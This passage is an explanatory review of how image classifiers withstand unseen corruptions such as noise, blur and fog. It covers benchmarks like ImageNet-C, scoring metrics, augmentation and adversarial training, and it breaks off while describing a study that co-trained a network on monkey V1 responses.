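# Robustness to unseen image corruptions from auxiliary training targets on clean images

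## The question, and how robustness to corruptions is measured

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "Persian cat" or "toy poodle". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from a large collection of labelled photographs. A corruption is a distortion that leaves the right label unchanged, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy JPEG compression. Corruption robustness is how well a classifier stays accurate on corrupted images. Networks trained only on ordinary sharp photographs tend to have little of it.

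Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the problem with a photograph of a Persian cat. The network VGG-16 labelled the original correctly. When they added Gaussian noise, a small random change to every pixel, it labelled the cat a chow-chow. With slight blur, it labelled the cat a toy poodle, but its answer was still correct under JPEG compression and low contrast. Dodge and Karam also tested four networks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Under strong noise, average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

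Noise activated many of the filters in VGG-16's first layer, and the disturbance persisted through to the last layer. Blur barely changed the first layer's responses, but the differences grew from layer to layer, and by the last convolutional layer the responses were far from those to the clean image.

The usual remedy is data augmentation, which here means adding distorted copies to the training images. Someone has to choose the distortions in advance, and training on them may not help with others. Another approach is to keep the photographs clean and have the network learn an auxiliary target besides the label. This target might be the responses of brain cells to the same photograph, the outputs of a network that is already robust, or the angle by which the picture was rotated. Could learning such a target prevent the mistake with the noisy cat without any noisy images in training?

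### The standard test sets

Most work on the question uses test sets modeled on the one Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wrote 15 corruption algorithms and applied each, at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The result, ImageNet-C, has 75 test conditions and 3.75 million images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption for each group of corruptions, so that researchers could tune a method without using the main test set.

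| Group | Main test corruptions | Extra corruption for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Each corruption imitates a real fault. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels, as bit errors do. An elastic transformation stretches or contracts small regions of the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruptions within a severity level where they could, so that no two images have the same fog.

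The corruption groups are a convenience, and their membership varies between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich list brightness under weather, whereas Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, list it under digital. Brightness is the mildest of the fifteen corruptions for the reference network, so a "weather" average depends on which list a study follows.

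Two smaller related benchmarks are common because they take less computation. CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions to 32 × 32 pixel images in ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet-C uses 64 × 64 images in 200 categories. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) notes that a network built for such small inputs cannot just be tested on shrunken ImageNet-C images, since shrinking could alter the corruptions.

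How the corrupted images are stored also affects the scores. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so they have some compression damage on top of the intended corruption. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) showed that these files are significantly harder to classify than images with the same corruptions applied in memory. CIFAR-10-C does not have this compression damage. Two ImageNet-C results are therefore comparable only if both teams used the published files or both applied the corruptions in memory.

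The test can become unfair at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because the distortion often hides the object altogether. Its results show that the older corruptions still reduce accuracy. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, becomes less accurate under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise from severity 4.

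Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, make the more basic criticism that the standard corruptions are unrealistic because they ignore the depth of the scene. Real fog thickens with distance, and when a camera moves, near objects blur more than far ones. The researchers built 20 alternatives, most of which account for depth, and found that existing robustness methods did much worse on them. A good score on ImageNet-C is evidence of robustness to its fifteen synthetic corruptions, but weaker evidence of robustness to real bad weather.

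### From error rates to a single score

The simplest summary is mean accuracy under corruption, which averages accuracy over the five severities of each corruption and then over the corruptions. It is easy to read, but it counts a one-point gain equally under every corruption, even though the corruptions differ widely in difficulty. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich used as their reference, misclassified 56.5% of images under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise.

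They therefore scored every network relative to AlexNet. For each corruption, they summed a network's error rates over the five severities and divided by AlexNet's sum to get the corruption error. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the fifteen corruptions. Both are expressed as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and widely used network, has a corruption error of 80 on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error there is 88.6%, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 71% of the noisy images, compared with 23.9% of the clean ones.

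A network's good mCE may partly reflect better accuracy on all images, clean or corrupted. The relative mCE removes this effect by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 loses about 47 points of accuracy relative to clean images and AlexNet loses about 45, which gives ResNet-50 a relative score of 104. Over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It classifies far more corrupted images correctly than AlexNet does, but its accuracy drops slightly more from its own clean level. The relative score must be reported with clean accuracy, because a classifier that guessed at random would lose no accuracy under corruption and would get a perfect score of zero.

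Studies of auxiliary targets often compare a network trained with the extra target to the same network trained without it. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used a ratio of accuracies. For each corruption, they averaged accuracy over the five severities and over five training runs from different random starting points, then divided by the baseline's average. They averaged these ratios over 14 corruptions, leaving out glass blur because it is slow to compute. A score above 1 (or 100%) means a gain over the baseline.

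Such a ratio can make a change look much larger than it is. For example, a baseline might reach 10% and 40% on two corruptions, while a new network reaches 15% and 38%.

| | Corruption A | Corruption B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| New accuracy | 15% | 38% | 26.5% |
| Ratio of accuracies | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.225 |
| Ratio of errors | 0.944 | 1.033 | 0.989 |

By the mean accuracy ratio, the network is 22.5% more robust. Mean accuracy has risen by 1.5 points, and an mCE-style error ratio improves by about 1%. All three figures are correct. The accuracy ratio gives most weight to corruptions on which the baseline had very low accuracy. This is defensible, since going from 10% to 15% means 50% more correct answers.

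However, the weighting favors gains on noise, because AlexNet's three highest error rates are all for noise. Five extra points of accuracy would multiply AlexNet's accuracy by about 1.65 on impulse noise and about 1.11 on brightness. A method that helps mainly with noise will therefore look better under an accuracy ratio than under mean accuracy, so raw accuracies are useful wherever a study reports them.

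### Training on two targets at once

The general method is older than modern image classifiers. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) described training one network on several related tasks at once with a shared representation, so that learning one task can help with the others. In the most common design, which *A Brief Review of Deep Multi-task Learning and Auxiliary Task Learning* (2020) calls hard parameter sharing, the tasks share most layers and each has a few output layers of its own.

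For the cat photograph this works as follows. The image enters the shared layers, which turn it into a list of numbers, the shared representation. One output computes a label from that list, and another computes a guess at the auxiliary target, say the firing rates of some neurons. Each output has a loss, a number that grows with its mistakes. Training reduces a weighted sum:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

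The weight λ sets how much the auxiliary target counts in the total loss. Each training step adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that total. Parameters in the label output affect only the main loss, and those in the auxiliary output affect only the auxiliary loss. The shared layers affect both, so both losses contribute to their updates, with the auxiliary contribution scaled by λ. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ trains the shared layers almost exclusively for the auxiliary target and may hurt classification. The auxiliary output can be removed after training, which leaves a classifier the same size as the baseline.

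Choosing λ by trial and error is common, but Safarani and colleagues let the network learn the balance. Their total loss was

main loss / σ₁² + auxiliary loss / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are trainable numbers that stand for the noise level of each task. The effective λ is σ₁² / (2σ₂²). Without the two logarithms, training could shrink the loss to nothing just by making both σs enormous. The point where the outputs part company matters too. Safarani and colleagues attached the auxiliary output to a fairly early layer, so everything above that layer learned from the labels alone.

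Both losses use only clean images, so neither rewards a correct answer on a noisy image, and the argument for a benefit has to be indirect. Many settings of the shared layers classify clean images about equally well but differ in how they handle noise. An auxiliary task supplies what Caruana called an inductive bias, a preference among solutions that the labels alone leave open. If outlines were more useful than fine texture for predicting the auxiliary target, joint training would make the shared layers rely more on outlines, which survive pixel noise better. A target that is just as easy to predict from fine texture does not have this effect. Hard parameter sharing works well only for closely related tasks, and it can do harm when the two tasks have little in common.

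A gain in robustness could come from the content of the targets or just from adding a second loss, because any second loss disturbs training, and disturbance alone can sometimes make a network less brittle. Researchers usually check this with a shuffled control, in which they assign the same targets to the wrong images. If the gain remains after shuffling, it did not come from information in the targets about the images.

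### What counts as never having met a distortion

In this literature, a clean image is one to which nobody has added a corruption. Ordinary crops and mirror flips are allowed, and Safarani and colleagues also rotated their training images by up to 15 degrees. Hendrycks and Dietterich set looser rules still for their benchmark. They allow training on distortions outside it, such as uniform noise, and they discourage training on the test corruptions but ask researchers who do so to disclose it. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions. "Unseen" in a paper's abstract can therefore mean several things. Studies of auxiliary targets complicate the term further, because distortions can reach the network through the targets as well as the images.

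In the strictest case, the classifier trains only on clean images, and whatever produces the auxiliary targets has never been exposed to distorted images either. Rotation angles are one example of such targets, since a program can generate them from the clean photographs. Any gain in robustness would then have to come from the auxiliary task.

With indirect exposure, the classifier trains only on clean images, but its targets come from a source that has been exposed to distorted ones. In a pure example, Safarani and colleagues first trained a network, the Oracle, on an equal mixture of clean images and images with the 14 test corruptions. They then recorded responses based on the Oracle's early layers to clean images only, and used these as auxiliary targets for a new network. The new network became more robust without training on any distorted images. This is good evidence that robustness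 can be transferred through targets on clean images, but because the Oracle had trained on the test corruptions, it is no evidence that robustness can arise without distorted images.

Brain recordings are harder to classify. In the same study, the monkeys viewed undistorted photographs during the recordings, and no distorted image entered any network's training on the monkey data. But the monkeys already had years of visual experience. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, stress that blur is everywhere in natural vision, because resolution drops steeply away from the centre of gaze and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus are blurred. They propose that this experience helps make biological vision robust. If they are right, training on neural targets indirectly exposes a network to blur through the animal's past experience.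 A laboratory monkey is much less likely to have seen JPEG artefacts or digital pixel noise.

Training photographs can also contain distortions from the start. ImageNet is mostly free of them. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) describes its training set as "largely sharp, high-quality images". Collections gathered from the web are more likely to contain them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a vast set of captioned web images, and easily found pictures that resemble the noise, blur, weather and digital groups of ImageNet-C. They also measured the distance between sets of images in the feature space of a CLIP model, where a larger distance means the sets are less alike. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for a new set of six deliberately artificial distortions.

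Training on such a collection exposes a model to fog and JPEG damage. Wang and colleagues' definition of corruption robustness requires training data free of the test corruptions, so under that definition an ImageNet-C score for a web-scale model does not measure robustness to unseen corruptions. This is one reason experiments on smaller, cleaner datasets remain useful, even though their networks are weak by current standards. Li and colleagues found that the best recent models match or beat human observers even on the new artificial distortions, so wide exposure may well bring some general robustness, though it is hard to say how much with web data.

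### Corruptions and adversarial attacks

Adversarial robustness is accuracy under small perturbations optimised to fool a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as the lowest probability of a correct label under any perturbation below some small size limit. They define corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct label when corruptions from a set fixed in advance are applied to test images. These corruptions do not depend on the model and may be large and plainly visible, whereas adversarial perturbations may be invisible.

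The word "robustness" on its own often means only adversarial robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich complained. Many studies of auxiliary targets report only this kind, and their results cannot be carried over to noise and fog. The two kinds do overlap, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on adversarial noise also helped with common corruptions. But *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that adversarial training significantly lowered accuracy under severe fog and contrast changes.

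## Training on distorted images: how far the benefit spreads

Researchers judge clean-image methods against data augmentation. Augmentation needs no brain recordings or second network, and it works very well when the test distortions are the ones used in training. It is less clear how much it helps with other distortions. Clean-image methods are most useful if augmentation does not fully protect against those.

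### One distortion at a time

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had people and networks sort pictures from part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. A random guess is right 6.25% of the time. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut off further processing, and then clicked on a category. Twelve experiments, each with a different kind of distortion, yielded 82,880 human trials. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed. They did slightly worse than people on low contrast and much worse on blur, rotation and uniform noise. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle.

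The team then trained nine ResNet-50 networks from scratch, one on plain colour photographs and each of the others on a different kind of distorted image. Where a distortion came in several strengths, the researchers drew the strength at random from the levels used in the test. The networks trained on distorted images beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on. On other distortions, they did slightly better than the network trained on colour photographs in a few cases and worse in others.

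A network trained on uniform noise was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

More variety in training did not fix this. Two further networks were trained on eight of the nine kinds of image at once, leaving out one of the two noises. Both reached high accuracy on all eight, but only about 11% to 14% on the omitted noise, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Other networks, trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion, improved on a few distortions they had not been trained on. But they had also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and Geirhos and colleagues thought this might explain most of the improvement.

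The network trained on blurred images was also close to chance under both types of noise. Jang and Tong propose that everyday blur helps make biological vision robust. If animals resemble networks in this respect, experience of blur alone would not explain their tolerance of pixel noise, though a network trained only on low-pass filtered photographs is a crude model of an animal's visual experience.

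Researchers still use these images, human responses and distortion-trained networks, for example in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), but the broader conclusion that augmentation does not generalise lasted about two years.

### Tuning the noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training with Gaussian noise, a simple augmentation, also improved robustness to many other corruptions. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and continued training it with noise added to half the images in every batch. They left the other half clean to preserve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training from scratch with noise gave worse results.

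They tuned the strength of the noise, σ, which is the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The best value was about 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38. Drawing σ at random from the benchmark's five levels gave almost the same overall score but helped less with corruptions outside the noise group.

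| ResNet-50 | Clean images | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Noise, σ from the benchmark's five levels | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |

The overall gain is ten points, but about three fifths of it comes from Gaussian noise, which was also used in training, and from shot and impulse noise, which resemble it. The gain on the other twelve corruptions, 4.8 points, is a fairer measure. Among those twelve, accuracy rose by about 11 points under glass blur, 10 under pixelation and 9 under JPEG compression, but by only 2 under snow. It stayed level under brightness and contrast changes and fell by 2 under fog.

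Another reason for caution comes from *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), which points out that many papers, including this one, chose their settings by looking at scores on the test corruptions. The resulting bias is probably small because only one number, σ, was tuned, but that choice still used some information from the test.

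The results on noise are especially hard to reconcile with the earlier failure. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no transfer between two similar types of noise. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to severity, because the earlier study used far stronger distortions. For instance, it added uniform noise to images already converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% contrast. The training also differed, because the 2018 networks started from scratch. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so severity is a plausible explanation but has not been established.

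The clean half of each batch matters a great deal. In an image with many pixels, Gaussian noise of a given σ almost always moves the image by nearly the same total distance, about σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these, so noise with σ = 0.05 moves it by about 2.8. A network trained only on such images learns to handle that distance, but isn't guaranteed to handle smaller ones. Kireev and colleagues found that such a network's loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and rose when the noise was weaker or stronger.

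Leaving half of each batch clean largely solved the problem. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% after standard training, 80.5% when every training image was noisy and 85.0% when half were. On ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet category, the figures were 47.5%, 46.7% and 55.2%, so adding noise to every image slightly reduced accuracy. This may also help explain why *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* had found only a weak benefit from Gaussian noise, since it too added noise to every training image.

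Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed noise with noise from a very small second network, the generator. The generator learns to make the classifier fail as often as possible with noise of a fixed total size, while the classifier trains to withstand it. Some of each batch uses noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that the classifier stays robust to them. This method, adversarial noise training, reached 51.1% on ImageNet-C and 47.7% without the noise group, the latter only 0.6 points above well-tuned Gaussian noise. A version that produced small clumps of noise instead of independent noise at each pixel did slightly worse on average but better under snow, which its patterns resembled.

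### Mixing many mild changes

The alternative to training on one well-chosen distortion is to train on many different mild ones. *AugMix* (2019) describes the best-known method of this kind. It applies a chain of simple, randomly chosen operations, such as shifting or shearing the image. A long chain can ruin an image, so AugMix runs several short chains on copies of the same image and blends the results in a weighted average. The blended images vary widely but stay recognisable.

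AugMix also adds a consistency loss, a Jensen-Shannon divergence that measures how far the network's predictions for several versions of the same photograph lie from their average. In Kireev and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, the blended images alone raised accuracy under corruption from 47.5% to 52.3%, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 59.3%.

On the full ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix scores 48.3%, and its clean accuracy rises slightly to 77.5%. AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness. Rusak and colleagues note that some overlap may remain, because posterising (reducing the number of distinct colour levels in a picture) looks rather like JPEG damage.

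Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, kept the blending and replaced the hand-picked operations with three broad families of random change:

- A spectral change passes the image through a small random filter, which can sharpen, smooth or otherwise alter its texture.
- A spatial change shifts the pixels along a smooth random field, as if the picture were printed on rubber.
- A colour change sends every colour value through a random curve.

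Each family has one setting for strength and one for smoothness. Subject to those, the researchers chose the most random distribution they could derive, so as to avoid favouring any particular distortion. They set the maximum strengths by eye, stopping before objects became unrecognisable. PRIME then builds three chains of up to three changes each and blends them with the original:

training image = λ₀ × original + λ₁ × chain 1 + λ₂ × chain 2 + λ₃ × chain 3

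where the λs are random weights that add up to 1. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 55.0% on ImageNet-C, and 77.0% on clean images, without using the consistency loss.

The table gives accuracy for each corruption, averaged over the five severities and rounded to whole points. The PRIME figures are from Modas and colleagues, and the rest are from Rusak and colleagues.

| Corruption | Standard | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | AugMix | PRIME |
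|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 41 | 62 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 41 | 61 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 38 | 61 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 35 | 39 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 54 | 48 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 49 | 46 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 40 | 47 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 44 | 51 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 47 | 54 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 69 | 72 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 51 | 58 |
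| Elastic | 45 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 57 | 60 |
| JPEG | 53 | 62 | 60 | 62 |

Models trained with PRIME do better on noise corruptions than models trained on Gaussian noise, even though PRIME never adds noise to an image. The researchers traced this to PRIME's colour changes. In an experiment on ImageNet-100, colour changes alone raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 67.4%, while spatial changes alone raised it only to 30.1%. Blending a picture with a recoloured copy of itself can produce speckles that look like shot noise, and blending it with shifted copies produces something like zoom blur.

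The test corruptions were unseen by the usual definition, since PRIME applies none of them, but its training images resembled the corrupted images more closely than AugMix's did. To measure this, the researchers took 1,000 photographs, made 100 altered copies of each, and found the copy nearest to each corrupted version in the feature space of a separate network, SimCLRv2. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the untouched photograph, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME, which also had the best score.

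### A test that looks different

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) had already studied this resemblance in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. In a small demonstration, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with geometric changes such as shifts and rotations became much better at recognising motion-blurred images, while networks trained with colour changes did not. None had trained on motion blur. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and an image laid over shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

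To measure such resemblance, they needed a distance between an augmentation and a corruption. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and used its last hidden layer as a feature space. The position of an image change t in that space is the average shift it causes:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

Two changes are similar if they shift the features in the same direction and by a similar amount, even if they alter the pixels in quite different ways.

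An augmentation method produces a whole range of changes, so the next step was to decide which of them should count. The obvious choice is their average, but it predicts robustness badly. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the average moved steadily away from the test corruption, yet the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. They suggest that networks can memorise rare examples. They therefore used the closest sample instead of the average one:

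minimal sample distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ among the sampled augmentations a

where c stands for random instances of the corruption. They drew 100,000 augmentations and 100 instances of each corruption, and averaged over 100 images.

To test whether this distance predicts error, they trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic image changes as its augmentation method. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with closer augmentations tended to make fewer errors. Brightness was a clear exception. The evidence is correlational, but individual cases fit the pattern well. For example, solarising, which like impulse noise puts bright pixels into an image, reduced the distance to impulse noise and hardly affected the distance to motion blur.

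If resemblance explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions that look different. The team wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that the new set was about as hard as the old one for a network with default training, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The new set is called ImageNet-C-bar, and its counterpart for small images is CIFAR-10-C-bar. The new corruptions include sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and a pattern of concentric waves.

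The next table shows how many percentage points each method takes off the error of a ResNet-50 with default training. That baseline's error is 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, so these errors are not directly comparable with the accuracies above.

| Method | What it adds to training | Error removed, ImageNet-C | Error removed, ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
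|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Operations selected to improve clean accuracy | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylised ImageNet | Photographs repainted in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | Blended chains of simple changes | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise training | Learned noise, clumped version | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
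| DeepAugment | Images from deliberately damaged image-to-image networks | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Both of the above | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on the old benchmark, but on the new one AugMix kept most of its advantage and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Methods that apply a wider range of changes generally kept more, perhaps because they are more likely to include something close to a new corruption. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar. Patch Gaussian reduced error by 10.0 points on the old set and 3.3 on the new one, while AugMix reduced it by 15.9 and 11.1.

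Even the surviving gains depend on a few corruptions. One of the ten, blue noise sample, resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure missed the similarity. Without blue noise sample and the checkerboard, the baseline error is 57.4%, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian are within 0.2 points of that. AugMix still beats the baseline by 3.1 points. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error by 31 points under single-frequency noise but by only about 2 under inverse sparkles.

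PRIME came out later in 2021, and Modas and colleagues also tested it on the new set. Its gain over standard training was 15.8 points on ImageNet-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, so it kept about 61% of its gain, roughly the same share as AugMix in the table. Some of augmentation's benefit therefore extends to corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual ones. A clean-image method that did equally well on both sets would have an advantage, even with a lower score on ImageNet-C, but researchers would miss it if they tested only on the standard fifteen corruptions.

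### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is also a form of training on altered images, although the alterations may be too small to see. For each training image x, it looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss, and trains the network on the result:

minimise, over the network's parameters, the average of [the largest loss on x + δ, for any δ of size at most ε]

The radius ε limits the size of the change. Most corruptions change an image by much more than any usual ε, so there is no obvious reason why training on such small changes should help with fog or blur.

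Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks built by other groups and found them less accurate on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a version of ResNet-152. The larger network improved slightly under snow and pixelation, but its accuracy dropped from 49.1% to 4.6% under fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% under low contrast.

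Kireev and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on CIFAR-10, and they convincingly explain the conflict. Earlier studies had used networks trained to resist strong attacks, without adjusting the attack radius ε for corruptions. A common setting on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. At that radius, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% of standard training. At 1/255 it was 82.7%. Training with a large radius lowers accuracy on clean images, and this loss carries over to corrupted ones.

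The best result, 83.4%, came from limiting the overall distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) to 0.1 instead of limiting each pixel separately. Tuning on the four extra corruptions gave the same limit, so the choice was not just a product of tuning on the test set.

On larger images, however, the benefit is small. With the same tuning, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Kireev and colleagues also developed a variant that perturbs the network's inner layers as well as the image, but alone it reached only 48.8%. It helped more when added to AugMix with the consistency loss, raising accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1%. Small-radius adversarial training thus avoids the damage that Rusak and colleagues found and helps a good deal on small images, but on ImageNet-sized images it improves accuracy far less than augmentation does.

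The smaller radius did not remove the weakness on fog and contrast either. On CIFAR-10-C, the best setting raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 83.4% and under JPEG compression from 79.3% to 90.2%, but lowered it under fog from 88.5% to 77.5% and under low contrast from 76.4% to 63.5%. Some loss of accuracy appeared even at a tenth of that radius. Training with Gaussian noise on half the images had nearly the same effect, with 78.7% accuracy under fog and 66.3% under low contrast. The two methods are quite different but share a pattern of gains and losses, which may reflect the spatial frequencies that each corruption affects.

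### Large pretrained models

All of these scores date from 2018 to 2021, and nearly all come from networks that are small by today's standards. They are out of date as a measure of what image classifiers can do. By 2025 the best models matched or beat people even on Li and colleagues' artificial distortions, although moderate noise still makes CLIP less accurate.

Mintun and colleagues' results included an early sign of this change. One of their comparison networks was pretrained on a very large, loosely labelled image collection and did not rely mainly on augmentation. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the newer ImageNet-C-bar, which was 20.0 and 18.5 points lower than the ResNet-50 baseline. It therefore kept over 90% of its advantage on the new set, while the best augmentation methods kept about 60% of theirs. It was also a much larger network, so its advantage cannot be attributed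 to the data alone.

This robustness may come from similar distortions in the model's training images, as Mintun and colleagues' own experiment with impulse noise suggests. If a network needs only a tiny share of such images to cope with a corruption, a web collection can supply them without anyone intending it. For example, if one picture in a thousand is grainy, a collection of a billion pictures has a million grainy ones, nearly as many as all the photographs in ImageNet's training set. Even some of ImageNet-C-bar's patterns may have counterparts among edited images and digital art.

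To test whether such a model would have become robust without the distorted pictures, researchers would have to remove them from the collection and retrain. This is expensive and requires a reliable way to recognise every relevant distortion.

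## Predicting monkey V1 responses to clean images

Augmentation requires at least a rough guess at what the distortions will look like. Animals recognise things under conditions nobody prepared them for, and *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues, 2019) asked what networks could borrow from them. Learning systems with different inductive biases can generalise quite differently from identical training data. Sinz and colleagues argue that the biases of artificial networks are rather unspecific, so the networks often rely on patterns that hold only in their training data. Their neural co-training hypothesis, as summarised in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), is that a network trained to do a task and predict neural responses at the same time would pick up useful biases from the recordings.

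Safarani and colleagues tested this hypothesis on image corruptions, using recordings from macaque V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges and bars. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether an auxiliary target on clean images can make a classifier robust, because it covers 14 corruptions, includes a shuffled control and compares the result with networks that learned from a robust source.

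### From recordings to training targets

Two male rhesus macaques looked at photographs while a thin probe with 32 channels recorded from their V1. The researchers recorded 458 neurons over 32 sessions. In each trial, a monkey kept its gaze on a small spot for 1.8 seconds while 15 photographs appeared one after another, each for 120 milliseconds. The monkey then received a drop of juice. For each photograph and neuron, the researchers counted the spikes (electrical pulses) between 40 and 160 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

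The pictures were undistorted greyscale photographs from ImageNet. The team used 24,000 for training models and 75 for testing, and showed each test picture 40 to 50 times per session. The repeats are useful because a neuron's spike count varies across trials with the same picture.

For the classification task, Safarani and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, also in greyscale, which has 100,000 training images, 500 for each category. The monkeys had not viewed these images, so the researchers trained a separate network, the Monkey Predictor, to estimate the 458 spike counts from an image. They ran it on all 100,000 images and used its estimates as the auxiliary targets. This gave every image a full set of targets and removed the trial-to-trial variability. The main network therefore learned from estimated responses rather than directly from the recordings.

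The scale of the images also mattered, because a V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the visual field. The monkeys viewed the photographs at 63 pixels per degree of visual angle, which is far too fine for a 64-pixel image. To choose a coarser scale, the researchers trained the early layers of a network to predict the neurons' responses at several resolutions, then froze those layers and trained the rest to classify images. Lower resolutions gave better classification. They chose 14 pixels per degree, which gave the best combined performance on predicting responses and classifying images.

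### Where the tasks join, and how the network weighs them

The main network was a version of VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014. The two tasks share its first five layers, up to conv-3-1, which Cadena and colleagues had found to be the best layer for predicting V1 responses. The network then splits into one path that continues through the remaining layers to the 200 category labels and another that leads to a small readout, which produces one spike count per neuron. The V1 targets can therefore directly affect only the first five layers of VGG-19.

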